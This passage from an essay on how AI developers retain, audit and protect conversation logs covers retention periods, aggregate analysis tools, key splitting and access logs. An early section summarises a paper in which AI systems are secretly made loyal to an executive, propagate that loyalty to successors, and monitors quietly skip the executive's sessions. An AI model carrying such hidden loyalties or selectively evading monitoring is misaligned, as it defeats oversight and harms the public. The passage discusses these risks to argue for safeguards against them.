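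A developer's competitors and the politicians who regulate it may use its models. If the developer searched their conversations, it could learn about a competitor's product or find something embarrassing about a senator. A private hint that it had the record might be enough to pressure the senator, even if the developer never published it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme abuse. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or expose it. The paper argues that these people could be replaced by AI systems that are more capable than top human experts and loyal to one person. For example, a chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI and order it to build successors secretly loyal to the executive. Those successors could build the same loyalty into later systems,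 perhaps eventually including one that runs military equipment.

Records offer little protection if an executive controls the systems that search them. An AI monitor could report every engineer who copied a file but skip the executive's own sessions. The log would then give false reassurance even though nobody had altered it. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that works even against senior executives, audits of models for secret loyalties, and sharing information about how a developer uses its computing power. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argue that one person could not remove others, such as government oversight.

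Their case rests on hypothetical coups involving AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. But even if a coup is very unlikely, an exemption for one executive is worth preventing, because the executive could use the exemption to hide an ordinary broken promise.

### Keeping less text

Deleting conversations sooner is the simplest protection. The invented developer handles 100 million sessions in 90 days. If it keeps text for 30 days, theft or a court order could expose about 33 million sessions. Keeping text for seven days would reduce that to about 8 million. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

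If records were deleted after seven days, weekly searches would still cover every session, but the developer couldn't go back to the deleted records after a complaint. Keeping a random 1 percent for later audits would, on average, preserve the record of only one breach.

Keeping only flagged sessions works better. But if the developer kept for two years every session that its first classifier flagged, it would hold about 800,000 innocent sessions, the ones that look most like crimes, alongside 720 breaches. If it deleted the sessions that its second AI model cleared, it would hold about 8,000 innocent sessions and 648 breaches, but it would lose the records of 72 breaches that the second model wrongly cleared.

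Courts can also prevent early deletion. The preservation order overrode OpenAI's normal deletion schedule, but it did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

### Reading conversations in groups

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024):

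1. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information.

Analysts using Clio see groups of conversations, such as "help with job applications", and the size of each group. The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it identified the right topic 94 percent of the time. The test measured how well Clio sorts common topics, not how well it finds breaches.

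Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to search for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, although each conversation looked harmless alone. But the invented developer's 100 breaches would probably be too few and too varied to form their own group, and would end up in larger groups such as "relationship advice". A group also can't prove who did what, so for some safety work Anthropic lets a few staff trace groups back to accounts. Users' privacy then depends on who those staff are and who checks them.

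Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a similar system that uses differential privacy to provide a mathematical guarantee, whereas Clio relies on models correctly leaving out private details. The noise Urania adds makes small groups even harder to see. A developer could therefore use either system to describe ordinary use and look for unexpected problems, but not to certify that there were no breaches.

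### Letting auditors ask without reading

Another option is to keep the log sealed and let auditors run queries on it. An auditor could submit a classifier that detects tracking requests and receive only the number of matches. The auditor chooses what to count, and no conversation leaves the developer's computers.

Carefully chosen questions can still expose someone. An auditor who asks how many sessions mention a certain illness, and then how many do so outside one particular account, can subtract the second answer from the first to learn whether any of that account's sessions mention it. The system therefore has to refuse some combinations of questions or add noise to the answers. A count alone also can't settle a doubtful case, so the auditor would need to read a few of the matching sessions under stricter rules.

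The copyright case shows why it matters who runs the sealed system. OpenAI set up a closely controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers could inspect its training data. The publishers say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches they had started and erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, that the loss affected only a temporary drive, and that they needed only to rerun their searches. An independent operator could have prevented the dispute. Hardware attestation could also show which software processed the auditor's queries, though not whether the developer had loaded every conversation.

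### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt the log and divide the key among several people, so that nobody can open the log alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person can't work out the key. Any two people can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. To require three people, they use a curve instead of a line.

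The number of keyholders who must approve a request matters. Suppose each of three keyholders independently has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 10 percent chance of blocking a proper one.

| Rule | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that a proper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named holder decides | 5% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

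Requiring any two of three holders to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. Requiring all three protects privacy best, but it lets a developer that holds one share veto an investigation of itself. If two are enough, an auditor and a court-appointed official could open the record of a breach without the developer's consent.

The calculation fails if the keyholders aren't independent, for example because the developer pays all of them. A court could also order enough of them to cooperate. And the developer handles each conversation in readable form before encrypting it, so it could secretly keep another copy. Splitting the key protects only the official log, so auditors still have to look for other copies.

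### Recording the people who look

Every search of the log should leave its own entry, with the reader's name, the time, the reason and the sessions opened. Such records have exposed intelligence staff who looked up people they knew. A 2013 letter from the NSA's inspector general to Senator Charles Grassley lists 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance systems since 2003. In one, a member of the military spent the first day of access looking up six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend, and an auditor noticed four days later. Some of the other cases came out only because the culprits confessed, so someone needs to review the access log for it to do much good.

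The same kind of access log that stops an employee from reading an ex-girlfriend's messages can also expose a whistleblower. In 2017, The Intercept received a classified NSA report on Russian hacking. According to an FBI affidavit, an internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the news outlet from her work computer. Investigators arrested her within days of learning about the leak.

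An AI developer could reduce this danger by giving the access log to an outside auditor and letting managers see an entry only after the auditor agrees that the access looks improper. Security staff would need an exception for emergencies such as the theft of a model, and they might respond more slowly to other cases. The auditor would also learn a great deal about the company's employees.

### Recording insiders more closely than users

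A developer can record the actions of executives and officials in more detail than those of ordinary users. An executive who approves an exception or turns off a safeguard can affect millions of sessions, while an ordinary user can harm a few people. Auditors are also checking the company's promises to the public, and users have made no such promises. Officials who use AI to exercise public power have a weaker claim to privacy in that work than citizens have in their own conversations. The ChatGPT preservation order covered individuals and exempted large organizations, which is nearly the opposite approach.

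The invented developer could arrange its records like this:

| Record | How long it lasts | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 7 days | Search software, unless it flags the conversation |
| Flagged conversations | Up to 30 days while staff review them | Approved reviewers |
| Confirmed breaches | 2 years | Any two of the developer, the auditor and a court-appointed official |
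| Exceptions and changes to safeguards or logging | 10 years | The auditor, at any time |
| Executives' and staff's use of internal models | 2 years | The auditor; managers only with the auditor's approval |
| Every look at any of these records | 2 years | The auditor; managers only with the auditor's approval |

An auditor who arrived in December could check every exception approved since the spring but could read unflagged conversations only from the past week. For earlier unflagged conversations, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's tests with planted breaches, and should therefore watch some of those tests as they happen.

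Insiders would try to work outside the system, for example by using a personal account or asking a junior colleague to type the prompt. Staff would also have less privacy at work, so the developer should limit the fifth row to use of its models and leave out employees' medical questions and conversations with lawyers. The chief executive's sessions would go into the same record as everyone else's. The auditor would need to test this by asking the chief executive to run a session and then looking for the entry.
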